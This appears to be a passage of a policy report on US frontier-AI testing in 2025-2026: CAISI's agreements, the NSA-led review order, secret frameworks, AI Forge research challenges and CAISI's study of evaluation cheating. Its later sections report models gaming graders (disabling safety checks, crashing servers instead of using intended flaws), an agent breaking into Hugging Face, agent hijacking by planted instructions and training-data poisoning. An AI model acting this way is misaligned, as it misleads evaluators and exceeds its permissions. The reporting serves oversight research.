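| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Subject | "A range of risk areas" | Abilities and risks that bear on national security; international competition in AI |
| Feedback to companies | Possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with AISI | "Voluntary product improvements"; no mention of AISI |
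| Other agencies | Not mentioned | Evaluators from across government may take part |
| Secret work | Not mentioned | Testing in classified environments |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Anthropic had already given government testers models without safeguards by 2025, so the line about reduced safeguards describes an existing practice. AISI was absent from the announcement, but the two institutes continued to work together and tested Kimi K3 that summer.

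The narrower subject and the classified testing are more significant. In a classified setting, testers can ask a model questions about weapons that they could not ask on an ordinary computer, but other people are less likely ever to read the results. In June 2025 Lutnick asked CAISI to lead "unclassified" evaluations, and the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still uses that word, but by May 2026 the agreements had gone beyond the mandate to include classified testing.

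CAISI works with the rest of the government through a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). CAISI convenes the group, whose members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. This arrangement makes sense because CAISI's staff know how to test AI, but knowledge of weapons, diseases and foreign hackers is spread across other agencies. Specialists from those agencies can join an evaluation and regularly give feedback through the group. US AISI set up TRAINS in November 2024, under President Biden, although DeepLearning.AI's article describes it as new.

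The agreements were still voluntary, and CAISI still had no power over a model's release. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to establish CAISI in law, but none had become law, so its existence depended on the Commerce Department.

### Did Mythos force a reversal?

Many journalists read the May agreements as a change in policy. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called them "a sharp change" from an approach that had put rapid innovation first. The usual explanation was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April.

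Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that these abilities would help attackers as well as defenders if everyone had them. The company therefore gave Mythos only to a small group of partners, to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Neither Anthropic's own safety policy nor any government required this restriction.

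On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House and Anthropic were nevertheless discussing how agencies might use the company's newest model. Five days later, the government's main cyber defence agency, CISA, still had no access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though Anthropic said it had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what the model could do.

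CAISI seems to have been ahead of the others. Politico reported on 14 April, a week after the announcement, that CAISI was already testing how well Mythos could hack. Reuters relayed the story but could not confirm it (Rajan, 2026, *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*). Anthropic's system card thanks unnamed "government organizations" for testing the model, which fits the report, though AISI may be one of them. If Politico was right, CAISI could move quickly because it already had the staff, the methods and a working relationship with Anthropic.

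The dates also show that Mythos did not restart the testing. CAISI could hardly have completed 40 evaluations in the four weeks between the announcement of Mythos and the new agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI had both described CAISI's tests in September 2025, and in the same month NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) stated that its scientists had been helping American developers in this way for a year. The work therefore dates back to the Biden administration, although NIST now credited it to Trump's Action Plan. Even the Axios story about a sharp change mentions, near the end, that CAISI had continued its testing.

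It is harder to say whether Mythos caused the expansion to three more companies. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) traces the agreements to a July 2025 pledge to work with companies on vetting models for national security risks, which would mean the government was carrying out an existing plan. But nine months had passed without any announcement of a new partner, and then three signed up within a month of Mythos. Large companies seldom negotiate agreements in four weeks, so talks may well have begun earlier and Mythos may have sped them up. Knowing when the talks started would settle the question, but neither CAISI nor the companies have said.

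Mythos had a clearer effect on the White House. Claims Journal reports that the president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director became more involved in AI policy after the announcement. Officials began to consider an executive order on government reviews of new models, and Trump signed an order in June. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes another proposal, under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state or local governments used them. One of its two sources said officials had been working on this before Mythos. Economic advisers worried that new rules would slow companies down, while national security officials worried about a major cyberattack.

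The Biden order that Trump revoked had already required developers to give the government the results of their own safety tests. A rule that new models must pass a government review would go further. The administration's vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" 15 months earlier, so this was a reversal, even though CAISI's testers had been doing much the same work throughout.

By early May the White House had also opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to another 70 organisations. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these organisations and the government. Officials' legal authority to stop the plan was unclear, and Anthropic did not say whether it would challenge them.

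## Who has controlled the American tests since June 2026, and who sees the results?

Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret American networks, has had the power to decide which new AI models qualify for a special government review. The public has seen almost none of the results. In June, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and it has apparently released only one since, on a Chinese model. Both changes happened without a renaming, and when CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn, its mandate hardly changed.

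### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns cyber defence for government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities. According to the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the part on new models works as follows.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA develop classified benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

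2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The agencies have to protect the company's secrets during that time.

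4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

Anthropic had done something similar in April, when it gave Mythos to a small group of partners first. The executive order puts the government ahead of the partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The government could therefore have a model well over a month before the public does. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

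All of this is voluntary. Trump included a clause that says the testing section does not authorise compulsory licences or permits. He gave the testers no power to delay a release and no instructions on what to do if they find something alarming. Officials can apply pressure in other ways, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for Congress, mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's briefing, warns developers that the voluntary review could also become a "standard of care", meaning the precautions a court would expect of a careful company.

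The order covers models based only on their hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that routinely deceived its operators, would not be covered unless it was also good at cyberattacks. By contrast, CAISI's mandate mentions biology and chemistry. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. The order gives the pessimists a stronger case than the new names did, because the instructions themselves are narrower.

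The order does not mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. This was a considerable demotion for a centre that is supposed to be the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal called the order a win for the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

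Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The agencies that examine a new model are therefore also likely to be its customers, which gives them good reason to look for flaws but also some reason to want the model soon.

### The instruction to stop publishing

The Journal reported on 9 June that officials, including Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, the reason was growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI would apparently keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government.

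The Journal's sources were anonymous, and the White House did not confirm the instruction. A spokeswoman said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". But there is little reason to doubt the report, because it fits what happened afterwards.

The stated reason is only partly convincing. It makes sense to keep attack methods secret, but a table of scores is much less useful to an attacker. CAISI had also published no full report on an American model since its renaming, so if officials wanted to keep the weaknesses of American models secret, there was little publishing to stop.

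Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected mainly because of the Chinese models. In a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese products. He also thought open findings helped other researchers do better work. He did not object to classified tests, and praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise". He asked only that officials let CAISI continue its mission and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. The headline of the press release, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), omits that qualification.

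The executive order is ambiguous about who decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The agencies are to share them "as appropriate", and the NSA's director makes "such a determination". Budd read the order as letting the director decide when to share, but the phrase more naturally refers to the decision on whether a model is covered. On either reading, the order gives the public no right to see the assessments.

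### The exception: GLM-5.2

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter. Z.ai had released the model on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) finished testing it on 8 July, so both the tests and the report came after the reported instruction to stop.

Nobody in government has explained why this report came out. Budd may have persuaded someone, or the pause may never have applied to Chinese models. The second seems more likely, because Trump's AI Action Plan had included an instruction for CAISI to publish its findings on Chinese models, but not on American ones. That month, AISI also published the results of its joint tests with CAISI on Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

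CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes some results favorable to the model. In 2025, CAISI had found agents built on DeepSeek's models easy to hijack with planted instructions, but the assessment reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open models did, but not as long as closed American ones.

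The model's safeguards against misuse were more uneven. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a known jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack and did not describe the purpose as malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

CAISI also rejected some of Z.ai's advertising. The company had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have trained on. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyberattack skills, as AISI had on most of its own tests.

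To compare GLM-5.2 with the frontier, CAISI had to print scores for American models. These are percentages, rounded.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (attacking part of a web browser) | 21 | 57 | 38 | 41 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39 | 66 | 48 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 42 | 80 | 61 | 78 |
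| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 75 | 90 | 87 | 81 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 91 | 93 | 91 | 96 |

The Mythos column is probably the closest thing to a public CAISI assessment of the model that had alarmed the White House. CAISI ran these tests with the filters around the American models switched off, to see their full abilities. In ExploitBench, a model gets a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Mythos was far ahead on that test, but GPT-5.5 did at least as well on the hacking puzzles.

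CAISI published measurements of how well Mythos could attack a browser, five weeks after officials had reportedly told it to stop because of models like Mythos. The measurements probably didn't help attackers, but they did help anyone trying to judge how quickly hacking abilities were growing. This suggests that CAISI could have published similar tables for every major American model without much risk.

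It doesn't seem to have published another assessment after that. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. When NIST updated the centre's web page with its new name in the autumn, GLM-5.2 was the only item under news.

### A framework companies had to remember

The executive order gave the agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, the detailed rules for giving the government access to models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official said the agencies had met the deadline but did not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Trump had classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, and many people expected to be able to read it. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we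 are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Officials presented the final text to companies on 4 August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, Axios reported, so the companies that saw it had to work largely from memory. Companies that had not been invited knew even less. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House would give details only to participating companies.

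Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Axios. They said it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. This is broader than the order's cyber threshold, at least on paper. One source summarized the definition as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean". Several offices would take part in the review, and models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to hand over versions close to release. Testing those versions gives a more accurate picture of what the public will get, but it doesn't address the risks from models that a company is already using internally. AISI would warn about those risks in October.

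The framework leaves out open models and does not restrict them after release. This is an odd choice for a pre-release test, because nobody can recall an open model afterwards. One possible defence is that the best open models trail the best closed ones by months, so government testers will usually have seen a more capable closed model first. That defence depends on the gap, which AISI had just found was shrinking.

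There was also no procedure for companies to report real-world incidents publicly. An OpenAI agent had recently broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios pointed out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

Critics from different political camps disliked the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the trusted partners or which companies were involved. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) reported a worry that Washington "may be quietly deciding who gets a head start". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had been largely absent from the preview and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text published. The complaint about fairness is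 strong because a small company can hardly plan for a review if it does not know whether its next model will need one, while its largest competitors have already helped to edit the rules.

On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government departments and offices under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is "now choosing which companies can release their products", without any law behind it. The executive order itself leaves release decisions to the developers, but outsiders cannot check whether the framework does the same. Protect Democracy reasonably argues that an administration that had already retaliated against an AI company should not expect blind trust.

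CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. A few days later the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, discussed the release in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), subtitled "Very partly". He was surprised by the speed of the release but less impressed by the contents.

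The administration also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The list of trusted partners was just as unclear. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify, and British officials did not answer its questions. The framework evidently did not settle whether Britain qualified, since Cairncross's office interrupted AISI's early access in September.

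### Three directors and $10 million

CAISI was in a poor position to defend its role. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has also been CAISI's acting director since then. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the confirmation of Fall's resignation to 20 July, the Monday after CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report. There is no public evidence that the resignation and the report were connected.

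ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. US AISI started with the same amount, but the centre now has models from more companies to test. OpenAI was among those asking policymakers to give the centre more money. This is unusual for a company whose products the centre tests, but OpenAI may prefer a tester it knows.

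The most important recent news about the centre's independence comes from two former government officials, who said in the same Associated Press report that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for current staff. Their account is plausible because Reuters had reported in October that officials from the centre would move to the White House, but neither former official publicly named the office.

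The current arrangement is harder to oversee because it is informal. If Congress had moved the centre by law, it would have specified who was in charge, and members could question that person. Instead, the centre still officially belongs to the Commerce Department. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it very hard to notice because the centre has stopped publishing.

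### From CAISI to CAISSI

The centre's latest name comes from Trump's terminology order of 29 September, not from any of this. The order applied to the whole executive branch, including the Pentagon. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence*, gives its number as 14434. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described it as part of an effort to change the public story about an unpopular technology. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

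Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that "super intelligence" takes over the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. The term therefore presumably covers even a simple spam filter. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition to Congress.

The centre has also kept every task on Lutnick's June 2025 list, from writing guidelines to resisting foreign regulation, according to NIST's current page. The main difference is that the centre now evaluates "SI systems" and signs voluntary agreements with "SI developers and evaluators".

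The centre's name changed in September 2026, but the more important change happened in June. The centre's mandate contains no duty to publish, so officials did not need to amend it to stop the reports. They also did not update it to reflect the executive order. Under the mandate, the centre is still the industry's main contact for testing and leads "unclassified" evaluations, while the NSA uses classified evaluations to decide which models are covered.

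A few days after the order on terminology, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and the government's dealings with companies and the public. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department, and all four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

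It is unclear whether the Force has any authority over CAISSI or the NSA's reviews. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI, the White House did not answer its specific questions and instead described the Force and a risk report that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. By November, the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the national cyber director, the Force and CAISSI all had some claim to a role in AI policy or testing, and no public document showed how their roles related.

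### More weight or less scrutiny?

There is a good case for giving security agencies a larger role. The NSA employs people who break into and defend computer networks, so it should be better than a small standards office at recognising a dangerous hacking ability. It can use secret knowledge of foreign attackers in its tests. Keeping a test classified also prevents developers from training their models to do well on it. And AI companies may find the NSA and the Treasury harder to ignore than a $10 million centre without a permanent director.

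Some people argue for moving CAISI closer to the White House. ABC News mentions the hope that this would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. So far the centre has gained some prominence, mostly through news stories about its troubles, but no extra funding.

The main concern is that few people can catch mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside validation. If the benchmark is badly designed, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and nobody outside a small group would know. Readers of CAISI's published report on DeepSeek V4 Pro could see how much the headline estimate depended on a few tests and judge it accordingly, but they won't be able to do the same with the NSA's benchmarks.

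Liu would keep the tests secret, but she wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards independently. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would examine. The agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because nobody can now tell why one company gets early access and another doesn't.

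This would be a clear improvement at little cost, but the research centres depend on the Pentagon and other agencies for contracts, so they would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government. They also could not tell the public what they had found. In a voluntary system, publicity is one of the few things that can make a company fix a problem it would rather leave alone, because customers, journalists and legislators can react to a bad result. A classified result reaches only officials and perhaps the company, so if they do nothing, nobody else knows there was a problem.

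## What became of the interpretability and evaluation items in the 2025 US AI Action Plan?

American agencies have done most of the testing that the Trump administration recommended in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but have barely started the research. CAISI has tested both American and Chinese models. The main research programme, AI Forge, opened to universities in June 2026 and had no projects under way in late August.

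### Three items in a plan to win a race

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Most of the plan is about winning that race through fewer regulations, more data centres and power stations, and exports of American technology. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described it as permission for companies to move as fast as they wanted, in contrast to the Biden administration's focus on safety.

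Three of the plan's 30 headings cover research on how models work and the testing of models:

- **Interpretability, control and robustness.** Officials wanted breakthroughs in understanding AI systems, keeping them under human direction, and making them withstand deliberate attacks.
- **An evaluations ecosystem.** Officials wanted better methods for measuring what AI systems can do and how reliable they are, and wanted more agencies to use them.
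- **National security risks in frontier models.** Officials wanted the government to test the best models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. They reasoned that because American models lead, the dangers in them are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has 103 recommended actions, 12 of them under its headings on interpretability and evaluation. The full text is in AGORA, a public database of AI policies.

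The administration also told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations managing the risks of their AI systems. The framework is voluntary, as the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) explains, so these deletions would not free any company from a legal duty. Like the British ministers who took bias out of AISI's remit, US officials dropped some social harms and kept weapons, cyberattacks and unpredictable models. They then told CAISI to study a political subject, whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

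### Why opponents of regulation wanted this research

The administration argued for interpretability on military grounds. Engineers often cannot explain why a language model gave a particular answer, so they struggle to predict what it will do next. An unpredictable system that helps soldiers choose targets could kill the wrong people. Officials concluded that the armed forces could not use AI systems "to their fullest potential" without breakthroughs in explaining and predicting their behavior.

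One can accept this argument and still oppose regulation. Regulation limits what companies may sell, whereas this research would give the Pentagon, as a customer, better grounds to trust what it buys. The government also has a reason to fund this research. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, argues in *AI Forge* (2026), its guide to the resulting programme, that companies neglect some of these problems because solving them brings no quick profit.

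The plan also leaves room for some uses of regulation. Officials wrote that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. They also asked NIST to help federal agencies test whether AI systems comply with the law. Neither step would create a new duty for companies, but better tests could make existing law easier to enforce.

### What the agencies have delivered

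The plan only recommends actions and is not an executive order, as Breaking Defense pointed out. The 12 actions had no budgets or completion dates.

| Recommended action | Agencies named | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF) | Begun: AI Forge opened to universities in June 2026 |
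| Give these subjects priority in the national AI research strategy | White House science office, which leads the strategy | Begun: request for public comments, April 2025 |
| Hold a hackathon to test AI systems | Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, NSF, universities | Unclear |
| Publish guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | Begun: CAISI published advice for evaluators in general, December 2025 |
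| Develop the science of measuring AI | NIST, Energy Department, NSF, other science agencies | Begun: includes CAISI's study of cheating |
| Hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year | CAISI | Unclear |
| Pay for places to try out AI in realistic settings | Energy Department, NSF | Begun: NSF funded several |
| Convene the NIST AI Consortium to develop new measurements | Commerce Department | Unclear |
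| Test frontier models with their developers | CAISI, with other expert agencies | Done and continuing: agreements with five companies |
| Test adversaries' models | CAISI, with national security agencies | Done and continuing: reports on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | NIST, CAISI, Energy and Defense departments, intelligence agencies | Unclear: CAISI lost two directors in 2026 |
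| Build and update national security tests | CAISI, national security agencies, research institutions | Begun: CAISI added private tasks to a public hacking test |

The two actions marked as done were the easiest, because the American institute, now CAISI, had been testing unreleased models since 2024. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington think tank, accepts CAISI's published reports as proof that it has a working evaluation program. The audit finds no public evidence yet of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure.

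Across the whole plan, the audit counts seven recommendations as completed by 27 August 2026, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. Outsiders could not verify the other 33. Agencies did better when they could finish a task by issuing a document than when they needed money or cooperation from others. The 12 actions follow a similar pattern, although the Wilson Center does not give a verdict on each one.

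The national research strategy is meant to guide AI research spending across the government, so it could matter more than its single row in the table suggests. NSF asked for comments on it three months before the Action Plan came out. In January 2026, that request was still the only step towards the strategy that the House Science Committee listed. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page puts the foundation's own AI investments at over $700 million a year, so moving a twentieth of that into interpretability and robustness would pay for dozens of large university projects.

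The hackathon was supposed to bring together talented people from universities to look for weaknesses in AI systems. CAISI has since written about red-teaming competitions, in which participants compete to find new attacks on AI models. These are similar, but the plan called for a joint effort by five agencies. The White House was already calling the consortium the "NIST AI Consortium" in July 2025, ten months before NIST officially removed "Safety" from the consortium's name.

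### AI Forge

AI Forge is the plan's research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA and NSF run it with CAISI's help. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The workshop produced a list of 15 research challenges, five for each subject, which DARPA plans to update every six months.

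The interpretability challenges address a weakness in current methods. Researchers can often find a pattern inside a model that appears whenever the model behaves in a certain way, but the pattern may not cause the behaviour. They can test this by changing the pattern and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. DARPA wants such causal tests to work on large models under stress, so that an operator can predict a failure instead of explaining it afterwards.

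Another challenge concerns failures that develop over many steps, when investigators cannot see inside the model at all. DARPA also wants software that explains models automatically, since experts cannot study every system by hand. It warns that such software could produce fluent but false explanations, which would make people trust a system too much. This danger is serious because a convincing explanation may make an officer less careful than having no explanation would.

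The control challenges concern making systems reliably do what people intend and keeping more capable future systems under meaningful human control. Lutnick had left this subject out of CAISI's instructions in 2025.

The robustness challenges deal with attackers. Someone who slips a few manipulated files into a model's training data can plant a weakness that appears only in particular circumstances. Companies probably train models on too much internet text to check it all, so DARPA wants methods that limit the damage from bad data. Other challenges cover groups of AI agents in which an enemy has taken over one member, and systems that keep learning after the military starts using them.

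DARPA holds that the operational benefits of that last kind of system outweigh the risks, so researchers should make it secure. A safety researcher without a military sponsor might first ask whether anyone should use it in a war. The programme's purpose therefore limits the questions it covers, though most of its subjects would look familiar to applicants for Britain's Alignment Project.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information published on 1 June, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that would last up to a year. DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year but gives no total budget. In the first round, the limit was $1.5 million per project, plus cloud computing costs. Even ten projects at that limit would cost $15 million, less than half the size of the Alignment Project. NSF is spending $380 million on another of the Action Plan's ideas, a network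 of laboratories that scientists can run remotely.

According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the contractor that runs the programme's website, the programme had 129 participating institutions in late August 2026 but no active projects or published results. The first call for proposals seems to have closed by then, so the first awards may have followed in the autumn. Since projects last 12 months, final results are unlikely before autumn 2027, more than two years after the Action Plan. Britain announced its own fund one week after the plan and had chosen 60 projects by February 2026.

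The rules may also keep some good people out. Each university can submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval before they can take part in the pitch stage. Many AI researchers at American universities are foreign, so this is a real drawback, though a common one in defence research.

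AI Forge researchers are supposed to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so anyone could build on it, including researchers at AI companies and in other countries. CAISI's testers, by contrast, had reportedly lost permission to publish their assessments within days of the programme's launch.

### How CAISI caught models cheating

CAISI's finished work in measurement science includes a study of how AI agents cheat on tests, which NIST published in December 2025. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to run programs or search the web, to complete a task in many steps. These tools make the tests more realistic, but they also give the model more ways to get the right result without solving the task as intended.

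CAISI defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. The definition does not require the model to break a stated rule or have any awareness of wrongdoing. CAISI divides cheating into "solution contamination", where the model finds the answer somewhere it should not have been able to look, and "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the task.

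CAISI already had detailed records, called transcripts, of what models had done in past tests. Reading them all would have taken people too long, so it built a tool in which other AI models did the first reading. It developed the tool in steps:

1. The first AI reviewers were deliberately "overzealous". They might flag every internet search, for example, so that they missed as little as possible.

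2. People read the flagged transcripts, threw out the false alarms and rewrote the instructions. Cases where the AI reviewers disagreed were especially useful, because they exposed unclear rules.

3. CAISI gave the reviewers the intended solution to each task, along with examples of what did and did not count as cheating. This made them much more reliable.

4. It combined the verdicts of several reviewers, and a person confirmed every case of successful cheating that it reported.

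The reviewers may still have missed some cases, so these rates are minimums.

| Test | How models cheated | Share of all attempts that succeeded by cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding answers on the internet | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looking up a newer version with the fault already fixed | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code only to pass the tests | 0.2% |
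| CVE-Bench (attacking web applications) | Crashing the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The rate for CVE-Bench is much higher partly because the test has only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a crafted request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so it counted this as a success.

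CAISI found that o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks on SWE-bench Verified this way. In one, a bug was causing a safety check in the code to fail, and the model switched off the check, so a real customer would have received software that still had the bug.

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one part of the study tried at least once to guess the secret answer to a hacking puzzle. Some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed right.

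Cheating distorts scores by adding points for a skill the model may not have. If two models can each solve 60 of 100 tasks without cheating, and one cheats to pass five more, it scores 65 and a buyer will think it is the better model, even though the only difference is that it cheated. Strict rules can cause the opposite error by barring methods that a real hacker would use, which makes a model look safer than it is.

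CVE-Bench was one of two hacking tests in CAISI's first report on DeepSeek. A cheating rate of 4.8% is too small to explain the 30-point gap CAISI found on that test between Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, unless one model cheated far more than average. But cheating at that rate could easily change the order of two models with similar scores.

CAISI was partly at fault. On Cybench, it had never told the models not to look up the answers, and it had left the answer to one puzzle in a file they could open. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the remedies. Coding tests now run without internet access, and models taking hacking tests can install software but visit only approved websites. CAISI also rewrote its instructions, and now tells models on CVE-Bench that crashing the server by other means counts as failure.

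CAISI advised other evaluators to share their transcripts where possible so that outsiders could look for mistakes. For SWE-bench Verified, public records had already let people check how far a loophole had affected the published rankings.

NIST warned in the study's conclusion that cheating might become a larger threat as models improved. In 2026, AISI found that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which suggests that the warning was right. CAISI returned to the subject that year in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

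### How the early verdicts held up

Safety advocates mostly welcomed the research items in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. That was too generous, since the plan gave the subject only three of its 103 recommendations and did not specify any funding. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, summarized the plan for Congress as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology.

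Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, also called the research items "great to see", but he wanted the government to add subjects that industry neglects, such as how AI agents interact. DARPA did this by making the defence of groups of agents one of its 15 challenges. This is the clearest case of a safety researcher getting what he asked for, at least on paper.

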